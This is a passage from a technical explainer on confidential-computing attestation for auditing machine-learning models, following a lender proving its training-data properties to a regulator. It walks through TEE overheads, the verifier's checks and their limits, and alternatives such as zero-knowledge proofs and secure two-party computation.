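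**Using a faster multiset hash.** Chantasantitam and colleagues also tried a multiset hash based on elliptic curves, which give similar security to PAL\*M's 2,048-bit prime with much smaller numbers. It cut the hashing time for the distribution task by 47 percent. However, its running time depends on the data, so that time could reveal something about confidential records. They recommend it only for public datasets and suggest another elliptic-curve method for private ones, so the lender could not simply use the version they timed.

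### What the TEE itself costs

All the baselines so far ran inside a TEE. A provider that uses one anyway, for instance to protect its customers' data, adds only the time for attestation. A lender that moves its work into a TEE just to satisfy the regulator also adds the time lost to the slower environment.

Chantasantitam and colleagues did not measure this second overhead, but cite *Confidential LLM Inference* by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025). This group from ETH Zurich ran Llama 2 models on ordinary servers and in TEEs, using hardware provided by Intel. On a single processor, SGX reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 5 to 6 percent and TDX by about 6 to 11 percent. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from using a virtual machine at all, which reduced speed by 2 to 5 percent.

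Overhead rose sharply when a model was spread over two processors in one server, to between 12 and 24 percent for TDX and up to 230 percent for SGX. This happened because the TEE encrypts traffic between the processors and its software places data poorly in their memories. A lender that runs its measurer on a two-processor server should keep the job on one processor if it fits.

For small jobs, a processor may be a better choice than a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that generating text with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost up to twice as much on a rented confidential GPU as on a processor with TDX. The processor's cost advantage disappeared when the system handled 128 requests at once or when the inputs were long. A lender that only needs to attest to a few answers from a small language model may therefore not need a confidential GPU.

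Measurements on GPUs vary much more. Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4 to 8 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, found a larger effect on Google's cloud. The first token took 22 percent longer with a 7-billion-parameter model and 28 percent longer with a 30-billion-parameter one. Throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The paper says it "drops by" 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure, which gives the increase in time per token instead.

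The software probably explains part of this variation. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures, lost only 1 to 3 percent of throughput on Blackwell GPUs after tuning their software. With standard software they lost 30 to 40 percent. They traced much of the difference to the processor's instructions to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One program they tested sent about 185 instructions per step of text generation:

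$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode, so this delay made it about 50% longer. In a simplified test, combining the instructions into one package removed nearly all of the added time. As with quotes, a fixed delay matters most when each step involves little work.

Moving data between the processor and the GPU also adds time. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 repeatedly between several language models. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, mainly because loading a model in confidential mode requires encrypting and decrypting it. A host that tests models for 20 lenders would therefore save time by finishing all the tests on one model before loading the next.

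When a model is trained on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds time. On eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 13 percent more time per training step. The increase was 24 percent when they used a less precise number format, which speeds up the arithmetic but leaves the same amount of traffic to encrypt. They attribute all of the added time to communication.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger slowdown. Training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long as normal on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown for that model to three times the normal training time. The newer result is probably the better guide for a prover buying Blackwell GPUs, because these encrypt the connection in hardware,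 but the two groups also trained different models and divided the work differently.

The slowdowns from the TEE and from attestation multiply. If the TEE adds 8 to 21 percent to the time for a test on an H100, and attestation adds 12.6 percent, as it did for Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a test that would take 100 minutes on unprotected hardware takes roughly 122 to 136. Attestation added only 2.6 percent when the test data was in protected memory, which would reduce the total to between 111 and 124 minutes. These estimates are rough because the measurements come from different machines and models, but in this example the TEE can easily take more of the lender's time than attestation does.

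## How a verifier checks an attestation, and what the check cannot show

The regulator has received two files from the lender. One is a short text that gives the share of women as 41 percent, along with the hash of the customer table. The other is an SGX quote that contains a hash of this text. The regulator should accept the figure only if it can confirm five things:

1. A genuine processor with current security fixes signed the quote.
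2. The quote is recent enough for the claim.
3. The measurer's code, and the GPU if there is one, had the expected measurements.
4. An endorser has certified this measurer to report this property.
5. The hashes and the result match what the lender claims.

The verifier checks the signature first because, without it, the lender could have made up all the other fields. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.) uses nearly the same order.

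### The signature and the security fixes

The quoting enclave signs the quote with its attestation key, so the regulator has to know that this key belongs to real hardware. A second Intel enclave on the same server signs the attestation key with a provisioning certification key, which Intel describes as unique to the processor package or platform. Intel issues a certificate for that second key. The regulator checks each signature in turn until it reaches Intel's root certificate, and it should have its own copy of that certificate.

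If the regulator only checked that the signature matched a public key sent with the quote, the lender could create a key pair on an ordinary laptop, fill in the measurement of the certified script, and sign "45 percent".

A genuine processor may still have a known flaw, so the quote includes version numbers for the trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB is everything the TEE's security depends on, such as the processor's microcode and Intel's own enclaves. Intel lists the TCB level among the checks for a TDX quote and publishes revocation lists for certificates that verifiers should no longer accept.

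Most owners install security fixes to protect against outsiders, but a lender that wants to forge an attestation has a reason not to. It could leave its server unpatched and exploit a published flaw, and the signature would still trace back to Intel.

### Freshness

A signature remains valid for years, so the regulator needs another way to tell a new quote from an old one. Otherwise, when asked about its current model, the lender could send the attestation of a fairer model it has since withdrawn. The regulator would notice only if it already knew the current model's hash.

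Because the prover and the verifier do not interact in PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp. However, whoever sends the request, possibly the lender's own staff, chooses the timestamp. A random number that the regulator publishes on 1 March is better evidence of when the quote was made, because nobody could have included it in a quote made in February.

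For single answers from a model, they prefer random numbers that expire. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the lender could ask the same question repeatedly and keep the answer it likes best. An expiry time limits the number of attempts. In their test, one attested question to Llama 3.1 took 43 seconds, so a number valid for five minutes allows six attempts on one machine.

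### The code and the GPU configuration

The regulator next compares the measurement in the quote with the reference value for the certified script. If it skipped this comparison, it would accept a signed result from a program that always reports 45 percent.

The Tamarin proof for PAL\*M shows that a verifier accepts a quote only if the prover's machine installed the virtual machine image that the quote identifies. The verifier still has to ask a trusted authority whether that was the right image.

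Debug mode lets the host read and change the enclave's memory. The regulator has to check separately that the enclave did not run in this mode, because the measurement can be the same with or without it.

For the model that reads applicants' letters, the regulator checks the virtual machine image, Intel's TDX module and the token from the GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results in such a token. One shows whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values; if they don't, the GPU may be running altered firmware. Another shows whether the random number in the GPU's report matches the one it received; if it doesn't, the report may be old or come from a different GPU. Without checking the token, the regulator could not rule out that the lender had used an ordinary GPU.

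### The measurer's right to report the property

A program that produces an attestation may be certified for a different purpose than the one the verifier needs. Laminator's inference enclave, for example, signs whatever answer a model gives. The lender could load a "model" that answers every query with "women: 45 percent". The signature and the measurement would both pass, because a recognised enclave did produce that text, but the regulator would be wrong to read it as a count of the training data.

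Laminator prevents this by linking each enclave's measurement to a template for the text it may sign. In the template for the counting script, the name of the property is fixed, while the share and the dataset hash are blanks that match any value. The verifier rejects a text with a different property name or an unexpected field. Duddu and colleagues allow decimal numbers only as text, because two computers might round the same number differently and make the comparison fail needlessly.

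In the prototype, the templates are part of the verifier's program. A regulator that uses several endorsers would instead need signed certificates and a way to revoke them. If someone finds that the counting script misses some records, every quote from that script remains valid until the endorser revokes the script's certificate and the regulator learns of the revocation.

### The hashes and the result

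The regulator then hashes the lender's text and compares the hash with the one in the quote. If it skipped this step, the lender could attach a genuine quote to a text with a better percentage.

The dataset hash in the text must also match the dataset hash in the proof of training. Otherwise, the lender could attest to a balanced table that it never used for the loan model. In PAL\*M, the verifier receives only the hashes of confidential outputs. It can match these hashes with those in other attestations, but it learns nothing about what the outputs contain.

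Finally, the regulator compares the result with its own requirement. The attestation does not show whether 41 percent is enough. When all the checks succeed, Laminator's verifier combines the signed texts for each model into a model card, a short document that describes the model's properties.

### Where the expected values come from

The regulator needs expected values from several suppliers:

| What the regulator checks | Who supplies the expected value |
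|---|---|
| Processor certificate, revocation status and TCB level | Intel |
| TDX module and quoting enclave | Intel |
| GPU driver and firmware | NVIDIA |
| Enclave or virtual machine image with the measurer | An endorser, or the regulator if it builds the program itself |
| Test set or published model | A certifying organisation or the publisher |
| Confidential training data | Another attestation with the same hash |

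Laminator and PAL\*M both use Intel's Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), software and services for producing and checking quotes. Intel generates and signs the data needed for the check and stores them in an online service. A cloud company or data centre can keep copies for all of its servers, so they don't each have to contact Intel.

Intel's signature prevents the owner of such a copy from changing the data, but not from supplying an outdated version. If the lender runs the copying service, it might give the regulator last year's revocation list. The regulator should therefore get the data from Intel or at least check how old the data is.

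Intel also provides a tool that drafts a policy for an enclave or virtual machine, which the user then adapts to their own workload.

For GPUs, NVIDIA creates the reference values when it builds each version of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Reference Integrity Manifest Service, verifiers can download these values from a central repository. A page on the IETF's wiki gives the repository's public address and the commands for listing the values. A regulator can therefore compare the values itself.

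A verifier can also leave the comparison with reference values to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, as Chantasantitam and colleagues did in their prototype. A third NVIDIA service reports whether the certificate that signed the reference values is still valid. Without this report, a verifier might accept reference values signed with a key that NVIDIA has withdrawn.

Intel describes its Trust Authority and NVIDIA's service as two independent verifiers for a TDX machine with an NVIDIA GPU. But each mainly assesses its own company's device, so the regulator does not get a second assessment of either one. If NVIDIA published a reference value for a faulty driver, Intel's assessment of the processor would not reveal the mistake. A regulator that refuses to rely on a foreign manufacturer cannot complete the first check.

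Online services may also stop supplying the data a verifier used. NVIDIA (2025) offers a free version of its attestation services for research and development, but "AS-IS" and without enterprise support. A regulator that may have to defend its decision in court years later should therefore store the certificates, revocation lists and reference values it used, along with the quote.

### Publishing attestations in a log

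A transparency log is useful as evidence because its operator cannot change or remove old entries without being detected. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses one to record a model's history from data preparation to deployment. Companies that provide machine-learning services install a program that attests to the inputs and outputs of each step. Customers usually leave the checking to a separate verification service.

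In Laminator, a verifier connects two steps by finding the same dataset or model hash in both attestations. When the *Atlas* program processes an input, it instead verifies that input's attestation first, then includes the attestation's hash in the output's attestation. The regulator can start from the finished loan model and follow these hashes back to the preparation of the customer table. If a preparation step has no valid attestation, the regulator can see the break in the chain.

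Chantasantitam and colleagues describe three differences between *Atlas* and PAL\*M. *Atlas* shows that a dataset or model went through the expected steps, while PAL\*M shows that an output has a certain property for given inputs. *Atlas* does not protect the GPU's work. It also hashes whole files, which does not protect records that a training program reads from disk one at a time. *Atlas* competes with their own design, but the last two points are serious for anyone who trains a language model.

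A log can still be useful for PAL\*M's attestations as evidence of when a quote existed. If a quote includes a challenge published on 1 March and was logged on 3 March, the lender must have made it between those dates. If an attestation key leaks in June, a forger could then sign a quote with any date, but could not insert it among the March log entries. The regulator can keep relying on the quotes logged in March if it is confident that nobody had the key then.

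A log does not force the lender to publish unfavourable results, so the regulator still needs the proof of training to learn which version of the table the lender used.

### Correct code and representative data

If all five checks succeed, the regulator knows that a certain script ran on a certain table and produced 41 percent, but not whether the script is correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy. An attestation can confirm that a training program used a differentially private method, but a bug in the program may leave the records with less protection than the method is meant to provide.

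A mistake in the counting script could be much simpler. The table might use the code F for women in applications from branches and the code 2 in applications from the website. A script that counts only F would always report too few women, but its quotes would still be valid. The endorser has to find such mistakes by reading the script and trying it on tables with known answers. This is easier with a description of the columns, which the lender can usually provide without revealing records.

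The description of the data may be false, and the hardware can't detect this. If the lender renamed a column from "retired" to "female", the script would count retired people and report them as women. Someone who has seen how the lender collects its data has to confirm what the columns mean.

A balanced total also doesn't make a dataset representative. The 41,000 women might all be applicants from one wealthy city, or their records might be ten years older than the men's. The regulator could ask for more attestations, such as one showing the distribution of women by region and year of application. Each would rule out one kind of imbalance, but someone still has to decide which distributions matter and what the population of loan applicants looks like.

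### Corruption after the start

The measurement in a quote describes the program as it was when the TEE started. Isolation keeps other software out afterwards, but the TEE still has to take in data from the lender. If the program that reads the table has a memory bug, the lender could craft a table that triggers the bug and overwrites the count. The quote would then contain the measurement of the certified script and a false percentage.

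Such bugs are common enough to worry about. In their paper on EVOLVE, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite recent flaws in PyTorch, TensorFlow and widely used model file formats. They also describe how someone could send a query to a smaller model than the customer paid for.

#### Monitoring what writes the output

EVOLVE addresses this problem by producing a proof of execution, which is evidence that a particular operation ran and that no other code changed its output. Earlier systems of this type were designed for microcontrollers and relied on hardware that servers lack. EVOLVE runs on unmodified TDX hardware and does the extra work in software.

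Say that the lender's virtual machine contains a large and a small loan model, and an applicant's contract promises a decision by the large one. An ordinary quote shows that both models were loaded. EVOLVE shows which one produced the decision:

1. **Preparation.** Before deployment, a compiler tool changes the program so that it sends nearly all of its memory writes to a monitor for checking. It does the same for calls whose destination is known only when the program runs.
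2. **Start.** The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the TDX module measures it with the rest, and the verifier can recognise it in the quote.
3. **Request.** The applicant's request names the large model. The monitor stores the input and allows only this model's code to write the output. Library code that both models share counts as part of the large model until the request is finished.
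4. **Monitoring.** If the small model's code tries to write the output, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation. It also protects the stored input and its own records.
5. **Report.** The monitor adds the input, the output and four status flags to the data that the hardware reports.

The flags record whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether all memory writes were allowed, and whether all monitored calls were allowed. The verifier accepts the output only if all four are 1.

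Chantasantitam and colleagues used F\*, a programming language for writing software with mathematical proofs, to verify the functions that make these decisions, but not the whole monitor. The rules they list cover the input, the output, the monitor and the flags, but not the model's parameters. A verifier worried about changed parameters should therefore ask how the system protects the memory that holds them.

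In tests on five datasets, requests with EVOLVE took on average 1.07 times as long as without it for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The results ranged from no measurable increase for the largest set of trees to 3.73 times as long for one of the networks. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so models that calculate little between writes slow down most.

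These ratios may overstate how much EVOLVE would slow a full attestation. The quote was measured at about 0.02 milliseconds, the time for a single call to the TDX module, whereas a complete signed quote took 17 to 32 milliseconds in Laminator's tests. The largest absolute increase was 1.86 milliseconds, on a baseline of about 6 milliseconds. If each request also had to wait for a signed quote, the same increase would be roughly 5 to 8 percent.

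The more important restriction is the type of software that EVOLVE can monitor. The prototype runs models compiled into C code directly on the firmware, without an operating system kernel, and its largest model is 29 MB. The lender's table-based loan model might fit, but it would first have to be converted from Python to compiled code. The model that reads letters does not fit, because NVIDIA's driver needs a kernel and the monitor cannot observe what a GPU writes to its own memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

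#### Measuring everything that enters

In their paper *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Huang, Kao and colleagues observe that attacks of this kind begin when the host sends the protected program an input its user did not intend. If the verifier can confirm that every input was as expected, an attacker has had no opportunity to take over the program.

Laminator hashes its input files, but the script that does the hashing is also the program under attack. An attacker who controls the script can make it report the hash of a harmless file. EXIA therefore moves the hashing to a separate component with higher privileges, which the protected program can't change. This component hashes each input before passing it on, so even an input that takes over the program has already been recorded.

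The measurements form a chain. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th input and $E_{i-1}$ the value so far, the new value is

$$E_i = h(E_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $h$ is a hash function. The final value depends on every input and on the order in which they arrived. The verifier calculates the same chain from the inputs it knows about and compares the results.

The lender's regulator cannot carry out this last step, because it has never seen the customer records and so cannot calculate the expected value. Huang and colleagues state that the current version works only if the verifier knows the inputs. It would suit a provider that trains on a public dataset, since anyone could repeat the calculation. It would also suit a lender that rents a server and wants to be sure that the host passed on its records unchanged, because the lender is then the verifier.

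The extra time is small for large jobs. EXIA added 0.47 percent to GPT-2's training time. For two older image-recognition networks, it added 0.44 to 5.89 percent in training and 0.53 to 18.30 percent in inference, depending on how many inputs the program handled at once. Huang and colleagues built one prototype on AMD's SEV-SNP, which has several privilege levels inside a virtual machine, and another on Penglai, an open design for RISC-V processors. For SGX, which has no such levels, they suggest using software to separate the component.

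Neither system detects an ordinary mistake in the certified script. If the script counts only the code F, it will produce the wrong figure from the expected inputs, and EVOLVE will correctly report that the certified script produced it. Huang and colleagues classify failures caused by legitimate inputs as reliability problems, not security problems, though the distinction makes little difference to a regulator that relies on the percentage.

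### The prover's access to the hardware

All the checks so far assume that secrets inside the processor stay secret, and every system in this section leaves out some of the ways that assumption could fail. PAL\*M, EVOLVE and EXIA exclude both side-channel and physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that PAL\*M does not cover, for example, tapping the memory connections or physically swapping GPUs. Duddu and colleagues leave it to the platform's developer to protect Laminator's attestation keys, including against side-channel attacks.

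Limiting a threat model in this way is normal, and reasonable for many uses of a TEE. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly fears other customers, software flaws and dishonest administrators, and may well trust the company to guard its buildings. In property attestation, however, the prover has the strongest motive to cheat, and a prover that owns the machine can physically open it at any time.

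Side channels also matter because they could expose the attestation key. Research on TEEs often deals with attackers who steal the data inside, but Duddu and colleagues are not concerned about leaks of the model or training data in their setting. A lender that spies on its own enclave already knows everything it would learn except the key. With the key, it could forge a quote that passes all five checks, and it could invent EVOLVE's four flags as easily as the percentage.

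Academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can recover attestation keys from current processors. Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to prevent physical attacks.

The regulator can't rely on the TCB level to rule out a leaked key. That level shows whether the owner has installed the available fixes, and a manufacturer that considers an attack out of scope may never fix it. Revocation helps only after someone has discovered the leak, which a cheating lender would not report. A regulator that accepts quotes from any genuine Intel processor would also accept forgeries made with a key from a single second-hand server.

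A regulator can therefore rely on a quote from a machine in the lender's own server room only as far as it trusts the lender not to attack its own hardware. The quote still protects against careless mistakes and against employees who have no access to the room. That may be enough for a customer who wants some assurance about a model's accuracy, but the quote is weak evidence if the lender faces a large fine for an unfavourable result.

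For such claims, somebody who gains nothing from the result should have physical control of the machine. A commercial cloud can fill this role for the lender, but not when the cloud company is itself the prover. If Google attested to one of its own models on a Google Cloud server, it would have the same physical access as a lender with its own server room, so an independent host would have to hold the machine.

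Moving the computation elsewhere only helps if the regulator can tell that it happened there. The quote does not show where the machine is, so the lender could claim to use a cloud while producing quotes in its own office. The regulator could check using the provisioning certification key, which is unique to a processor package or platform. The host could give the regulator a list of the certificates for its machines, and the regulator could reject any quote that leads to a certificate not on the list. To produce an accepted quote in its own office, the lender would then need a key from one of the host's servers, which it cannot physically open.

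## What to do when a party has no suitable hardware

A lender that doesn't own a server with a TEE can often use someone else's. The measurer, the quote and the regulator's checks then stay the same. If it can't use a TEE at all, it has to show its model to a third party or use cryptographic or statistical methods instead, which are slower or less reliable.

### Renting a TEE from a cloud company

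The lender starts a confidential virtual machine at a cloud company, checks its quote, uploads the encrypted customer table, and releases the key only to the certified measurer. Customers that must prove how they handle a purchased model can do the same, so in a market where 521 parties need a TEE, not all of them have to buy one.

The cost compared with an ordinary machine depends on both the hourly price and the running time:

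$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{p_c}{p_o} \times \frac{t_c}{t_o}$$

Here $p$ is the price per hour, $t$ is the time the job takes, and the subscripts stand for the confidential and the ordinary machine. In an invented example, the confidential machine costs 10 percent more per hour and takes 20 percent longer, so the lender pays $1.1 \times 1.2 = 1.32$ times as much. The increase matters for a fine-tuning run of several days, but hardly for counting 100,000 records, which takes seconds and is billed at the cloud company's shortest billing period. The lender should also check the smallest machine on offer, because it may have to rent every GPU in a server to use one of them in confidential mode.

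Chantasantitam and colleagues did not design PAL\*M to withstand physical attacks, so the lender has to trust the cloud company's staff not to extract the customer records, and the regulator has to trust those staff not to help the lender forge a quote.

Renting does not help a lender whose records may not leave its premises even in encrypted form.

### Sharing a neutral host's TEE

Several lenders could instead share one machine run by a host that gains nothing from the results, such as a testing laboratory. PAL\*M would need few changes for this, because its initiator can already send the inputs with the request. Each lender would encrypt its table so that only the measurer can read it and send it to the host's machine, and the host would return the quote.

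This has some advantages over 20 separate rentals. The regulator needs only a short list of approved machines, and the endorser can certify one version of each measurer. The host can also keep a record of every run, so if a lender has five versions of its table counted and submits only the most flattering result, the regulator can see the other four.

Capacity is a problem only for large jobs. Counting records for 20 lenders would take minutes, but training GPT-2 with attestation took 425 minutes on one H100, so 20 jobs of that size would occupy the machine for about six days.

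Finding a host that everyone accepts may be harder. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that trusted third parties are rarely practical for audits, because they must see trade secrets, need rare expertise and have to guard against leaks, and often nobody is acceptable to both sides. A TEE weakens the objection about trade secrets, because the host sees them only if it attacks its own hardware. But 20 competitors and a regulator still have to agree on the host, and one successful attack on it could expose the customers of all 20.

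### Sending the model to a certifier

A lender can do without a TEE if it is allowed to disclose its model to a certifier. The certifier measures the model's accuracy on its own computers and signs the score. Any number of customers can then check the signature. The certifier can also keep its test set private.

Duddu and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's certification service covers only what the certifier can compute. For example, it can't show that the lender trained the model with differential privacy or that a particular refusal came from this model. It also doesn't help with a table that the lender may not disclose.

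Even the model may be too sensitive to send. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that trained models can memorise and leak sensitive examples, and give this as a reason institutions withhold both data and models from auditors. For example, a language model fine-tuned on applicants' letters could reproduce parts of them.

If the training data are public, a certifier can also repeat the training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this as an existing way to audit a model, in which the provider releases the data, the random seed and the final parameters, and the auditor runs the training again. This has the same reproducibility problems as retraining inside a TEE.

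### How a zero-knowledge proof replaces the hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender runs the computation on its own ordinary computers and produces a cryptographic proof that it did so correctly. The regulator or any customer can check the proof without special hardware. Nobody has to trust a chip maker or the people in the lender's server room.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing them. To prove the share of women, it could commit to a column with a 1 for each woman and a 0 for everyone else, padded with zeros to $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ entries. It then has to prove two statements about the hidden column:

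$$x_i^2 = x_i \text{ for every entry} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i x_i = 41{,}000$$

The equation on the left is true only for 0 and 1, which stops the lender from entering one woman as 20. The lender can prove the sum with the sumcheck protocol, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as a common building block in proofs about neural networks. The protocol checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, 17 in this case. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial. A prover with a false total almost certainly could not keep its answers consistent.

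The regulator doesn't have to be online for this. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving fine-tuning, replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of everything the prover has committed to so far. The prover can't choose these hashes freely, so it can produce the whole proof alone and give the same proof to 500 customers.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, a system that would suit the lender's whole claim. The model provider commits to its dataset and model and publishes a proof that training on the dataset produced the model. An auditor can later request any function of the dataset and model, such as the share of women or a search for copyrighted works. The provider computes the function privately and publishes the result with another proof. Both proofs refer to the same commitments, so the provider can't use a different dataset for the audit than it used for training.

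ZKAudit is no better than a TEE at detecting false records. It also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. Some versions of the underlying proof system need public parameters that several people generate together. More than 75 people had contributed to the parameters available to ZKAudit, which are secure if at least one contributor was honest.

### Why zero-knowledge proofs of training are slow

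The proof system works with whole numbers modulo a large prime, whereas models normally use floating-point arithmetic. Even rounding has to become a set of equations. To prove that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number, ZKAudit checks that

$$2a + c = 2cb + r \qquad \text{with } 0 \le r < 2c$$

For $a = 17$ and $c = 5$, the correct answer is $b = 3$, since $39 = 30 + 9$ and 9 is in the allowed range. A prover that claimed $b = 4$ would need $r = -1$ and fail the check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that this rounding improved accuracy by up to 11 percent over ordinary integer division, because training depends on many very small changes to the parameters.

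More precise numbers make the proof slower. For one training step on a single image, proving took 47.5 seconds at the lowest of four precision settings and 328.3 seconds at the highest. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds at every setting. Rented computing time for the cheapest complete audits cost $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

The proof must also cover every intermediate value, including the gradients that determine how each parameter changes. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model requires about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The software can run on an 80 GB GPU only because it processes one layer at a time. A lender without a TEE may therefore need an expensive GPU, but it can be an ordinary one such as the A100.

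Chantasantitam and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sanjam Garg and others in which proving took between 518 and 4,200 times as long as training a logistic regression model. A one-minute training run would therefore need about 9 to 70 hours of proving. The absolute time can still be short, because logistic regression is so simple. Duddu and colleagues cite the same work as taking 72 seconds to both train and prove one pass over 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes each. The lender's table has 100,000 records, so a proof of training would be practical if logistic regression were good enough for its loan decisions.

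Decision trees are another option for tabular data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers proofs that a tree meets a fairness requirement. It describes training as generally much harder to prove than inference, because training runs for a long time, involves random choices, and builds each step on the one before.

### Results for neural networks and language models

In 2023 Duddu and colleagues ruled out zero-knowledge proofs because no efficient ones existed for backpropagation, the calculation of gradients in neural networks. Several groups have since built such proofs, but they remain slow. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 1,000 iterations would take more than ten days to prove.

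Fine-tuning is easier to prove because only a small adapter changes. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For 1,000 steps, that is 34 to 69 hours. By comparison, PAL\*M's attestation added about 2 percent to the time for fine-tuning in a TEE.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Xia et al., 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on adapter size. Its final proof covers the whole run, is 4.1 MB, and takes 0.18 seconds to check on a laptop. The paper gives no model size for this result, so it may not be an improvement over VeriLoRA.

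In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the trainer commits to the finished model, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. The trainer proves how well the committed model does on them, without having to prove how it was trained. This is useful for a regulator that worries about lenders training on the test, because the model is already fixed when the lender sees the texts. The regulator needs new texts for the next model, since the lender has now seen these. The regulator could also test fairness by comparing the model's error on letters from women and from men.

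This method works for models that the lender has already trained, but it provides no evidence about the training data. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token text would take 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They added up benchmarks of the main operations to get these times, so a complete proof may take longer. At 41 seconds per letter, proving a test on 5,000 letters of that length would take about 57 hours.

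| System or source | What the proof covers | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training iteration | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | No size listed | 16.8 to 31.2 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Result on a 512-token text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 s |
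| Liang and colleagues | Result on a 512-token text | 13 billion parameters | 131 s |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 s |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures come from different hardware and different levels of precision and security. They also list a much faster result of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That result comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed, so a lender should not rely on it yet. If it is confirmed, proving single answers from a language model would become practical, though proving training would still take a lot of computation.

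Proofs of stronger properties can be slow even for tiny models. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that it took 45 seconds to prove a mathematical guarantee about a digit classifier with three layers of 20 neurons. Nearly all of that time went into lookup arguments, which prove that each value of a non-linear function appears in a table of correct values.

All these systems also prove statements about a model with whole-number or fixed-point parameters. If the lender makes its decisions with a floating-point version, the proof does not strictly apply to that version, so the lender should deploy the one it made the proof for.

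### Secure two-party computation

Duddu and colleagues chose secure two-party computation for their 2023 system. The lender splits each value $x$ in its table into two random-looking shares whose sum gives the original:

$$x = x_1 + x_2 \mod Q$$

It sends one share to each of two servers, run by different companies. Neither server can learn anything from its own shares, but the two can still compute with them. Suppose $Q = 100$ and three records contain the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a woman.

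| Record | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 63 | 38 |
| B | 0 | 27 | 73 |
| C | 1 | 85 | 16 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 2 | 75 | 27 |

Adding 75 and 27 gives 102, and the remainder after dividing by 100 is 2, the number of women. The real system compares the count with the regulator's requirement while the count is still split into shares, so the regulator learns only whether the table passes. The servers then train the model on the same shares, and the regulator receives both halves of the result and combines them. This links the table to the model, since the lender cannot swap the data between the count and the training.

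The lender can't run one of the servers itself, because the version of the protocol that Duddu and colleagues used works only if every party follows the rules. A cheating lender could turn "fail" into "pass" by flipping its share of the answer. Protocols that resist cheating exist but cost far more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that using one to train an eight-layer image network might require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000.

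If both servers are honest, the method makes no false accepts or false rejects. But if the companies running them collude, they can add their shares and read every customer record. Duddu and colleagues expect data protection law to prevent this. So the lender and the regulator need to trust two service companies instead of a chip maker and whoever holds the machine.

The count itself requires only about 0.01 GB of communication. Training accounts for nearly all the time and communication. For a model that estimates age from hand X-rays, secure training took 1,367 seconds and 228.54 GB of communication for a single attestation. For two versions of a census model, it took 1,081 seconds and 874 GB for one, and 2,110 seconds and 1,438 GB for the other. These are very small networks, and in the X-ray case the servers trained only the last few layers on top of an existing model.

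Communication may be a greater obstacle than time. Transferring 1,438 GB takes more than three hours at one gigabit per second and costs about $129 at the rate behind the $450,000 estimate, about nine cents per gigabyte. A small lender could afford that once, but each new verification requires the servers to train the model again. A provider with 500 customers would pay about $65,000 for data transfer alone, unless the customers agreed to rely on a single result.

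### Inferring the share from the model

The regulator can also train the classifier from the 2023 paper on practice models, then use it to infer from a finished model whether the training data met the requirement. Duddu and colleagues gave this classifier only the first layer of each model, where earlier research had found the clearest traces of the training data.

The lender only has to hand over its model. The regulator needs an ordinary GPU and data similar to the lender's, and it can reuse the classifier for every lender with the same requirement. For the census data, training took 56 minutes in total, or about three minutes per lender in a market of 20 lenders.

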